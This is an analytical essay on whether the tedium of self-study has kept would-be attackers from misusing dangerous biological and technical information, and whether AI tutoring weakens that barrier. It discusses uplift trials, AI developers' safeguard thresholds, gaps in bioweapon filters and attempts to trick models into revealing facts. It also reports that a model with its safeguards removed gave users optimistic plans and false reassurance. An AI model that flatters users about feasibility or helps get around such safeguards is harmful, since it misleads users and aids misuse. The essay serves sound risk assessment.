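# Does the effort of self-study limit the misuse of dangerous information, and does AI tutoring change that?

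## What it costs to turn public information into a skill

Much of the technical information that someone could use to cause serious harm is public. It is in textbooks, journals, manuals and forums, and a lot of it has been there for decades, yet very few people have used it that way. One explanation is the effort barrier, the months of study, tedium and repeated failure between reading about a technique and being able to carry it out. On this account, most people who want to hurt others never get through that work. AI systems now explain things, answer questions and find a learner's mistakes at any hour, so it matters how much protection the barrier ever gave.

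In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says people should begin by asking about terrorism "why there is so little of it". The first part of his answer is that most people don't want to do it. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, she says, it is very hard to tell whether missing knowledge or something else stops people.

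### Information, skill, materials and will

To do serious harm by technical means, a person needs information, skill, materials and the will to do harm, all at the same time. Information is what someone could find using a good library or search engine. Skill is the ability to do the work oneself, including when something goes wrong. Materials include equipment, supplies, money and a place to work. Nearly all skilled people lack the will to do harm.

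Arguments about AI and misuse often fail to distinguish between information, skill and intent. A chatbot that recites a fact supplies information but doesn't necessarily change anyone's skill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats the three separately. His model multiplies the number of people with a given background by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share whom nobody would catch or stop, and the share who would try in a given year (the intent rate). Because the terms multiply, lowering one barrier matters less when the others are strong, and lowering two together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system's capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through someone's intentions and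 actions.

A private project also needs materials and laboratory access, which tutoring can't provide. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports one expert's rough guess that only about one in a hundred people who work in suitable laboratories has the long, unsupervised access such a project would need.

Part of skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from a mentor. It is why a theatre student who reads every biology textbook still can't do careful bench work. How much it matters is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, suggested to Transformer that some of what people call tacit knowledge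 is only scattered, and that people need years of experience to hold the pieces together in their heads, while an AI system does not.

### Learning to repair an engine alone

In AI tutoring, an AI system explains, answers questions, checks work and finds errors while a person does a task. How much effort this could save depends on where the person's effort goes without it. A harmless example is someone trying to fix a broken lawnmower with a shelf of manuals and no mechanic to ask.

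A learner first has to find the right page, which is hard when the manual covers a different model year or the useful forum thread uses a word they don't know to search for. Search engines reduced this work long ago, and AI reduces it further. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior software developers, AI has replaced search, forums and documentation as the first place to look, and one developer calls it "a tutor that's there for you". Götting contrasts getting everything synthesized in one answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Tutoring differs from search mainly because a search engine returns documents and leaves the reader to fit them to the case. John Bailey, who argues the hopeful side in Bailey and Warner's *AI Tutors*, says AI gives access to expertise, where books and the internet gave access to information.

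Then the learner has to decide whom to believe. Three threads name three different faulty parts, and a beginner can't tell which author has ever repaired an engine. A tutor gives one answer, fitted to this engine, but the beginner has to judge whether the tutor is right. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), which draws on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Some of the effort of judging sources therefore shifts to judging the tutor, and it still falls to the beginner, who is least able to do it.

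People forget how much prior knowledge self-study requires. The manual is written for readers who already know what a torque setting is, and looking up each unfamiliar term leads to another. Even advanced training in a different field may not help much. The Transformer reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database and glazed over at the results. The reporter thought a chatbot could explain the terms, but that turning them into anything usable would still be exhausting work.

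The same thing happened in a small programming experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. In a pilot with 20 people, only 60% of those without AI finished within 35 minutes, compared with 90% of those with it, and recordings showed people stuck on ordinary syntax unrelated to the library. Shen and Tamkin then added a few written hints about syntax. In the main study, 22 of the 26 people without AI finished, as did all 26 with it. The groups were small and the two studies had different participants, so this is suggestive at best, but the hints seem to have provided much of the help that the AI had. A tutor has the advantage of being able to work out which hints a particular learner needs.

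Practice is harder to shorten. People have to learn by feel how tight a bolt can go before the thread strips, and a tutor's description of that feeling doesn't reduce the hours by much. AI systems that can see and speak may help more than text-only ones. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says video and voice are probably essential for any AI assistant that helps people with little skill do hands-on work, but notes that the interfaces its researchers used were still unrefined.

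Next, the engine doesn't start. The manual lists a dozen causes. The learner tries four fixes, and the fifth breaks something that used to work. A mechanic in the room might have identified the fault by ear in seconds. Many self-taught people probably give up at about this point. A tutor has the most to offer here, because it can ask what the engine sounds like and say what to check next. Righetti uses the term "AI Lab Coach" for a future system that could do this for laboratory work, teaching specialised skills and helping to troubleshoot.

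There are two reasons to doubt how much an AI tutor can help. In *AI Tutors*, John Warner, the sceptic of the pair, points out that a wrong answer can have many origins, and recalls students who said they understood when their faces showed they didn't. A tutor that has only what a confused person types may miss the confusion. The second reason is more fundamental. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and resolved them alone. If they are right, learners need some of the frustration of finding faults to build the skill, and a tutor that removes all of it will leave them less skilled.

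Finally, self-study takes persistence, such as spending a third weekend in the shed on a mower that nobody is waiting for. Bailey expects AI tutors to encourage and reassure learners. Warner says the biggest hurdle is getting students to use the material at all, and cites Laurence Holt's "5 percent problem", in which only about 5% of students use online mathematics programs as recommended and the rest gain little or nothing. That figure doesn't transfer directly, because it describes children whom somebody else told to study, and people who chose their own goal, even a harmful one, may be more persistent. A tutor can't supply the learner's desire for the result, but it can make a project require less patience by shortening a setback from a weekend to an hour.

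### Tutoring and delegation

Delegation means having the AI system do the task, so the person does not need to learn how. The same chatbot can teach a person to do a task or do it for them, sometimes within the same conversation.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, Yao (2026) distinguishes uses of AI by whether learners still do their own practice. AI can replace practice by producing the answer, or complement it by explaining, hinting and checking. Both uses produce polished work while the tool is available, and the difference shows only when the person has to perform without it. Yao sees a precedent in robotic surgery, where the expert at the console needed trainees less and the approved ways of learning the craft stopped working.

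People easily slip from learning with AI into delegating to it. Among the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's main study, seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, while four had the AI write the code and pasted it in. Another four started by asking questions and ended up delegating everything. Two had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code. Their behavior looked almost the same as delegation, but they learned far more. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. These were paid crowd workers who wanted to finish the task. A person planning harm resembles them in that one respect, because they want the skill only as a means to an end.

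When people delegate work to AI, what they produce may not show what they have learned. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the month when they first detectably used an AI coding agent, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. The data can't show whether the developers learned any of the new languages or the agent kept writing the code for them.

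Tutoring reduces the effort of learning a skill, whereas delegation lets a person avoid learning it. This matters for misuse because people keep the skills they learned through AI tutoring after an AI company closes their account, but they can delegate work only while they have access. Delegation also suits some work much better than other work, since a chatbot can write software but can't do the physical parts of a task.

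### Measuring the gain

Uplift is the gain in a person's success with AI help over what the same person could do with the internet alone. The comparison with the internet matters, because people with nothing at all would make any tool look powerful. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

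where the people without AI keep their search engines and documentation. A value of 1 means no gain, and 5 means a fivefold one. If nobody succeeds unaided the ratio runs off to infinity, and they treat that as a flag for a new capability.

The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without help, so researchers usually estimate uplift with a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to get help or not and compares the groups. Vaccaro and colleagues want to add a condition in which the AI works alone. If the AI does as well alone as with a person, the person was delegating the task and only passing on the AI's output.

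A rise from 1 success in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 gives the same ratio, U, as a rise from 10% to 50%, and in a small trial the denominator may be zero only by chance. Organisations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, the British government's AI safety institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI, when it uses the word, has applied it to changes between versions of a model. Some company policies come close to describing tutoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets a critical threshold at "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives a non-expert material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

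### Whom the barrier has to stop

Even a large, well-measured uplift is weak evidence of harm on its own. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, AI systems can lower existing expertise barriers by combining and interpreting what is already online. The report also finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, given the practical barriers that remain, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

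The effort of self-study limits misuse only if it stops would-be misusers who could get everything they need besides the skill. A would-be misuser is a person who wants to cause serious harm and would use a technical skill to do so if they had it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people in a country want to do harm, that 100 of them could get the materials, and that 2 of those 100 already have the skill. If a tutor teaches the skill to 8 of the other 98, the number of people able and willing to do harm rises from 2 to 10. If instead only 3 of the 1,000 could get the materials, and 2 of them were already skilled, even the best tutor could add at most one person. The tutor adds nobody if the unskilled never meant to study because a simpler weapon suits them. Helping hobbyists learn faster doesn't change the count either, unless some of them also want to do harm.

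AI tutoring may also make more people want to try, since a project that looks feasible could tempt people who would be put off if it looked hopeless. Righetti's scenario with capable AI coaching allows for something like this by doubling the intent rate among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology.

There are three main views on whether the effort of self-study limits misuse. One is that it keeps out most people who would misuse dangerous information, and will continue to, because they lack patience. Another is that AI tutoring removes this protection by shortening the failures that used to make people quit. The third, which Olvera heard from biosecurity practitioners, is that study was never the main obstacle, and that attacks are so rare because laboratory work is hard, access is poor and there are easier ways to do harm.

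## The view that effort keeps most would-be misusers out

The case that effort keeps most would-be misusers out has four premises. The skills that could do serious harm take long, dull work to learn. Few people can sustain that work. People with that persistence tend to have careers and a lot to lose. And people drawn to violence tend to be impulsive, so they choose something easier.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets out much of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he thinks it is too weak to rely on. He warns that AI could give malicious but otherwise average people the abilities of an expert.

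### From dull work to few attackers

The premise about dull work is the easiest to accept, at least for biology. Amodei thinks causing mass harm by biological means still takes enormous expertise. Even if an AI system guided someone through the process, as tech support might, he expects it to take weeks or months. Some harmful skills, particularly in computer crime, are quicker to learn, so the argument is weaker there.

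It is also plausible that few people can keep up such work, as Holt's "5 percent problem" suggests. A better test would be how long people who intend harm keep studying, but that is hard to observe.

Amodei writes that someone able to start an epidemic is probably a resourceful scientist with a doctorate, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, who would gain nothing from mass murder and lose a great deal. He concludes that people with more ability to cause such harm may tend to have less motive. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the letter attacks that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Amodei thinks such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual.

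The argument depends on that negative correlation more than it may seem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one adult in 10,000 wants to cause mass harm and one in 1,000 could finish the necessary study. If the two traits are unrelated, one adult in 10 million has both, so a country of 250 million adults would contain 25 such people at any one time. That is a lot, given that Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. So people who want to do harm are much worse than average at sustained study, or there are fewer of them than assumed here, or something else stops them.

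The claim that violent people are impulsive needs qualifying. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, examined the investigative files on 63 shooters in the United States between 2000 and 2013. They found that 77% spent a week or longer planning and 46% spent that long obtaining what they needed. They could establish the planning time in only 34 cases, and they left out attacks that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, so the 77% is probably too high for shooters in general. Most of these shooters still didn't act on impulse, but a week is much shorter than months of study, and what Silver and colleagues count as planning is mostly choosing a target and working out the practicalities. A weaker version of the premise therefore holds: many violent people plan ahead, but their plans seldom require them to learn anything difficult.

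European figures fit this weaker form. Ten EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, according to Europol's annual terrorism review, *EU TE SAT 2026*. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods. In a breakdown of Europol's count published by ASIS, the most common methods were stabbing (15 attacks), bombing (11) and arson (7).

However, attackers' use of simple methods doesn't prove that effort put anyone off. The practitioners Olvera interviewed think that attackers weigh a method's drawbacks against its benefits, and that conventional weapons suit almost any real aim better than a biological one. Someone might choose an easy weapon because it is better for their purpose, or because the hard one would take months to learn. The effort barrier has worked only in the second case, and counts of attacks by method can't distinguish the two.

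### Patience, even with a guide

Amodei writes that the best objection to his own fears, and one he has rarely seen raised, is that even if AI systems can help with an attack, the people who would gain most from the help may never use it. He writes that most individual attackers are disturbed and behave unpredictably. Biological attacks may not appeal to them, because such attacks could infect the attacker, can't easily single out particular victims and don't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. A months-long process may also require "an amount of patience that most disturbed individuals simply don't have", even with AI guiding each step.

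Amodei's objection goes further than the claim that self-study is hard. A tutor makes self-study easier, but in his objection the person has an excellent tutor and gives up anyway because the project is long. A tutor can prevent wasted weeks but can't speed up the parts of the work that take a long time even when they go well. The objection would be much weaker for any task that people could delegate outright, because they would then need little patience.

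Amodei nonetheless calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on", partly because motives can change for any reason or none. He describes murder as going through something like fads: serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, and no new technology explains the switch. Killers appear to have copied one another. If so, the present lack of interest in difficult methods is a poor guide to the next decade. But a new fad would make people more interested in a method, not more patient in learning it. Untrained people can commit both kinds of murder in his example, so it doesn't show that a method that takes months to learn could catch on.

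He also objects that the focus on disturbed loners leaves out ideological terrorists, who will often spend much time and effort, as the September 11 hijackers did. Their example shows that some violent people are patient, but such people may be very few. Gwern, in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, quotes the sociologist Charles Kurzman on how hard they were to find. According to US officials, there were 19 hijackers because the organizer couldn't find and send more, and al-Qaeda dropped a simultaneous West Coast attack for lack of qualified people. The hijackers also had an organization behind them, which someone studying alone does not.

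Amodei's last reply is that even if the motive is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". How much this matters depends on how many people try. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of getting through, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a barrier stops 99 in every 100 people who try to get past it, there is about a 10% chance that at least one person gets through when 10 try, and about a 63% chance when 100 try. Amodei reasons similarly. He would bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years. He doesn't estimate how many people would try, but he worries that the number could be large. His reply is convincing where one success could kill millions. It matters less for fraud or ordinary hacking, where stopping most offenders is worth a lot even if some get through.

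### What attackers are after

Relying mainly on the political scientist Max Abrahms, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks the record refutes the common assumption that terrorists choose violence as a means to a political end and try to be good at it. In one study of 648 groups between 1968 and 2006, only 4% obtained their strategic demands. Groups turn down compromises that would give them much of what they ask for, attack rivals who share their platform, and carry on after their stated grievances are resolved. They know of methods that would do far more damage but hardly ever use them.

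Gwern's explanation is that people join for company and status. In interviews, 1,100 members of Turkish groups were ten times more likely to say they had joined because of friends than because of ideology. In a separate sample of about 172 jihadists, nearly two thirds had joined with friends or had a longtime friend who was already in.

If that is right, most attackers have little reason to take up a long technical project. They want comradeship more than effectiveness, and they wouldn't find comradeship in months alone with a chatbot.

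Gwern also retells a story that supports the premise about having a lot to lose. In the early 1970s the Palestinian organization Fatah wanted to dissolve Black September, its most ruthless unit. A Fatah general told the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman that the leadership introduced the men to about a hundred young women and offered money, apartments and nonviolent jobs to those who married. He said that afterwards none of them would agree to travel abroad, because they feared being arrested and losing their families. The story is weak evidence because it is one man's account of his own success.

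Comradeship can also make tedium bearable, which weakens Gwern's argument as a defense of the effort barrier. According to Gwern, members of Italy's Red Brigades spent more time on paperwork than on attacks or training. People who will do paperwork for their comrades might study for them too. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons, under a member with university training in virology. The effort didn't deter the cult from starting, but the project failed, which Amodei attributes to a lack of expertise and resources.

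Gwern considers attackers like Kaczynski, who had no contact with like-minded people, extremely rare. But a tutor would make the most difference to such loners, because they have no comrades to learn from.

### What a quiet record can show

Many people already have relevant skills and do no harm with them. Manheim told Transformer that most people aren't interested in terrorism because "they're busy." Batalis adds that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them. More people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

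Even if no trained biologist had ever attempted an attack, that wouldn't show that biologists are less likely to attempt one than anyone else, because there are too few of them. If 10,000 Americans had earned a biomedical doctorate every year for the past 25 years, they would by now have lived about 3 million person-years since graduating. Suppose none of them had ever attempted an attack. By a statistical rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet, we could be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by the number of person-years, which is about one attempt per million people per year. At that rate, the whole US population would produce more than 300 attempts a year.

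Nor does rarity show that effort is doing the screening. The expected number of attacks in some period is roughly

*A* = *W* × *q* × *s*

where *W* is the number of would-be misusers, *q* is the share of them who would finish the learning, and *s* is the share of those whom nothing else would stop. A quiet record means that *A* is small, but any of the three could be the reason. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers, 1% finish the learning, and nothing else stops 10% of those who do. That makes one attack. Ten would-be misusers who all finish, with the same 10%, also make one attack. A tutor that raised *q* from 1% to 10% would add nine attacks in the first case. In the second it would add none, because everyone already finishes. Righetti's separate estimates of ability and intent rest heavily on judgement.

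There is some evidence that motive matters a good deal. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, combined databases of individuals and groups from 1990 to 2016 to find what predicted the pursuit of biological weapons. The strongest predictors seemed to be the type of actor and its ideology. This helps explain who starts such a project, but not how many lost interest and stopped.

Measuring the effort barrier would require counting abandoned attempts, which hardly anyone can do. A person who downloads some papers, gets stuck and gives up after three weekends has usually done nothing that the police would notice. If the barrier works as its defenders believe, it produces many failures that nobody records, and the result looks the same as if nobody had tried. Batalis contrasts this with computer crime, where researchers have a huge sample of both successful and failed attacks.

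Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones because different kinds of people could carry them out. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, accepts that biological attacks by individuals and small groups have so far killed very few people. He expects this to change because technology keeps reducing the knowledge, talent, motivation and resources that a catastrophic attack requires, which will bring in people who have no interest in smaller attacks. He gives the example of someone who believes that the planet would be better off without humans, and who would see a small attack as pointless suffering and so do nothing until it seemed possible to kill everyone.

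Kaufman expects some would-be misusers to be capable, careful people who could work in secret for years out of conviction, though he says they are not common. However many there were, they would be missing from every database of past attacks. They would have both patience and motive, and the screening argument depends on those being found in different people. Tedium wouldn't stop them, and AI would help them mainly by substituting for talent and resources.

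Vasco Grilo, replying to Kaufman on a forum, thought the danger depends on how fast safety measures spread and whether technology favors attack or defense. A more basic problem is that Kaufman doesn't estimate how many of these people exist. He says their views are disproportionately common among engineering-minded people but gives no data. The record of past attacks doesn't show the number either, since it would look the same if no such people existed.

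## The view that AI tutoring removes this protection

The fear that technology would let individuals kill on a huge scale predates chatbots. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described it in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were almost impossible to get, and chemical and biological programs had tended to be large operations. He expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor big facilities, writing that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Because their products could copy themselves, he argued, a few people could do enormous damage.

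One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. After recalling a novel in which a molecular biologist takes revenge with a plague, Joy wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Kaczynski had the motive and the patience to keep up his campaign for 17 years, but he had trained in a different field.

Joy treats knowledge as the last barrier. A great deal of technical knowledge has moved online since 2000 without any attack of the kind he feared. This suggests that access to information isn't enough, though it doesn't refute Joy, who was writing mostly about technologies that didn't exist yet. Amodei read the essay when it came out and now finds it too pessimistic but prescient. He adds a factor Joy left out, the discipline it takes to turn knowledge into ability.

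### How AI would join ability to motive

Amodei agrees with Joy that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two seldom go together. Acquiring the ability takes intelligence and discipline. An AI system with a specialist's knowledge that guided its user through each step would replace much of both. It would give "the disturbed loner who wants to kill people" the ability of a virologist with a doctorate, without making him the kind of person who usually earns one. Amodei concludes that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive".

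This view starts from the same facts as the view that effort keeps out most would-be misusers, but draws the opposite conclusion. If long study protects the public mainly by filtering out unstable people, the protection comes from the process of learning, not the secrecy of the knowledge. An AI tutor that shortened this process would remove the protection, even if it revealed nothing new.

Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. He answers that if an attack requires great ability, everyone who succeeds at it will be able, even if few people with the motive are. He predicts that if AI removed that requirement, many less able people would appear among the attackers, as they already do among school shooters. His answer works for attacks that take great skill, but most terrorists use simple methods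 that almost anyone could manage, so the difficulty of the attack can't explain why those terrorists would be well educated. If they are, ability and motive may be less negatively correlated than Amodei thinks, and there would be less of a correlation for AI to break.

### Help that works like technical support

Amodei says he is more worried about interactive help than about "fixed or static knowledge". He compares this help to technical support, which lets someone who knows little about computers fix a complicated fault. If a printer won't print, the relevant facts are all in the manual, but the person on the phone is useful because they ask which light is blinking, suggest something to try, and use the result to decide what to suggest next. Amodei imagines this kind of help continuing for weeks or months, with a process that might otherwise go wrong.

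On this view, whether a single fact gets out makes little difference to the risk. According to Amodei, Anthropic designed its safeguards to stop extended, interactive advice, but people sometimes mistakenly believe they have beaten them by tricking a model into revealing one piece of information. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) likewise contrasts real-time help with what a website can offer.

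Models have become very good at troubleshooting laboratory problems that someone has already described. Anthropic reports that on a test of such problems in virology, its AI system Claude went from scoring below leading experts to comfortably above them within a year, even though the experts answered questions only in their own specialities. In September 2026 its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of the test, against an expert average of 0.22. But a beginner also has to notice the problem and describe it properly, which the test doesn't measure because whoever wrote the question has already done both.

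The comparison with technical support also depends on the helper usually being right. When Anthropic had people test Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed, the model offered optimistic plans and reassured users about practical obstacles, then readily revised the plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught its errors more often, while others tended to carry them forward. Anthropic thinks the problem may be worse in the version it tested than in the one it released. Still, a beginner who trusts a confident wrong answer could lose weeks before finding out, so a tutor like this would add some setbacks while removing others.

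### Why the starting point matters

How much AI tutoring increases the number of dangerous people depends on how many already have the skill and on whom the tutoring helps. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 ordinary adults have some dangerous skill, while only 1 of 1,000 would-be misusers has it. The example ignores materials and everything else they would need. In one version, AI teaches the skill to a tenth of the people in each group who lack it. In the other, AI makes everyone 11 times as likely to have the skill as before.

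| People with the skill, out of 1,000 | Without AI | AI teaches 10% of the unskilled | AI multiplies everyone's chances by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 10 | 109 | 110 |
| Would-be misusers | 1 | 101 | 11 |

If AI teaches a tenth of the unskilled in both groups, the number of skilled ordinary adults rises about elevenfold and the number of skilled would-be misusers rises about a hundredfold. In general, if a share *s* of a group already has the skill and AI teaches it to a share *g* of the rest, the number of skilled people grows by a factor of

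1 + *g*(1 − *s*)/*s*

which gets larger as *s* gets smaller. So the better the old screening worked, the more dramatic its loss looks. The factor can mislead, though, because AI adds about 100 skilled people to each group. If 10 of the would-be misusers had been skilled to begin with, they would have ended up at 109 instead of 101.

If AI instead multiplies everyone's chances by the same amount, the correlation remains. Would-be misusers are still a tenth as likely as other people to have the skill, though 11 of them now have it instead of 1. For AI to break the correlation, as Amodei expects, it has to help undisciplined people about as much as disciplined ones. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, but an average gain of that size could occur whether everyone benefited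 equally or the gain went mostly to people who would have worked hard anyway.

### What AI developers did

Anthropic acted on this view in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. According to its report on the decision, the threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

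Anthropic added the new protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. They were meant to stop extended help with the whole process, and the company said they weren't aimed at single facts that anyone can look up. In January 2026 Amodei went somewhat further, writing that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a STEM degree in another subject through the whole process.

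OpenAI gave a similar warning a month after the release of Opus 4. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that upcoming models would probably reach the level OpenAI calls High, at which they could meaningfully help "novice actors with basic relevant training". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected this of some successors to its o3 model. OpenAI planned to give the public high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with troubleshooting laboratory work, the kind of help Amodei thinks matters most. It admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions".

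That July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It then did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model.

These thresholds describe people with some technical training, not complete beginners. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's concern as being about people with "little to no scientific expertise", but OpenAI's own definition specifies some relevant training, and Anthropic's specifies a basic STEM background. Anyone who has finished a science degree has already kept up several years of difficult study. Such a person may lack the necessary knowledge but, unlike Amodei's loner, doesn't obviously lack discipline.

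Anthropic's position on its 2026 models is still precautionary. Its current rules set a threshold, CB-1, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to produce and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, but it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did. With safeguards in place, it judged the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic was less worried about Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model released in June, because it thought the model would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make and use such weapons, though it was somewhat uncertain about this.

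A second threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could stand in for the few leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 doesn't reach it, and later decided the same about its successor, Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision about Mythos 5.2, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed its mind.

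Anthropic now sells its strongest model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards have had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't cover the platforms where roughly 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. Many of the vendors responsible for vetting those contractors couldn't have screened out even the less expert people whom CB-1 is about.

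Anthropic has also become more worried about people who are already skilled. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, citing sophisticated actors and state weapons programs among its reasons. In September 2026 it disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic took these cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" were linked to significant research with possible military uses, but not as a sign that attacks using Claude's help were imminent.

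In a survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite, more than 100 national security experts instead saw the chief threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. The five cases don't contradict that view, since unskilled people may have given up when the filters blocked them, or may never have tried. But the cases are no evidence that disturbed loners are already learning biology from chatbots.

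In September, OpenAI (2026) gave its most serious rating of the year to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it released that reached the Critical level, above High, in cybersecurity. An AI system can do much of the work in cybersecurity itself, so the rating is more relevant to what people can delegate to AI than to whether an impatient person could learn a skill.

### Whether guidance can replace persistence

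The argument assumes that a guide can make up for missing persistence as well as missing knowledge, but neither Amodei nor the developers offer direct evidence for this. People in Anthropic's planning trials had at most two days to write a plan, so the trials can't show whether they would have kept going for months. Anthropic lists "actor persistence" among the things such trials leave out, and Amodei concedes that many disturbed people may lack the patience even with a guide.

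A tutor could still help more people finish by preventing setbacks, even if it made no one more patient. Suppose a project normally involves 20 serious setbacks, and a patient person has a 10% chance of giving up at each one, while an impatient person has a 50% chance. Without help, about 12% of patient people finish, and about one in a million impatient people do. If a tutor prevents half of the setbacks, those figures rise to about 35% and one in 1,000. If it prevents 18 of the 20, they rise to 81% and 25%.

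These numbers are made up, but they show how much the argument depends on the quality of the tutor. A tutor that prevents half the setbacks makes impatient people a thousand times more likely to finish, but nearly all of them still fail. Only an extremely good tutor brings their chances anywhere near those of the patient group. Amodei is writing about AI he expects to be better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so he may well have a tutor that good in mind. Even then, people also give up because they get bored or find something else to be angry about, and preventing setbacks wouldn't stop that.

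The argument requires much less of the tutor when the would-be misuser is already patient, like Kaczynski or the careful people Kaufman worries about, because the tutor would only have to teach them a new field. The developers' thresholds, which refer to STEM graduates, fit such people better than they fit the loner.

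## The view that study effort was never the main barrier

On the third view, most people would fail to misuse dangerous information even with patience and a good tutor. They would be stopped mainly by a lack of know-how that people can't pick up alone, a lack of materials and somewhere to work, or the risk of getting caught. If so, making study easier would remove an obstacle that was rarely the deciding one.

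The best-known defender of this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview from early 2024, she says that people misjudge biological weapons because they reason from nuclear ones, where the hard part is getting scarce material. Biological supplies have many ordinary uses, so people conclude that the weapons must be easy to make. When she asked a Russian scientist whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon, he said of course. She then had him go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, and by the end he decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

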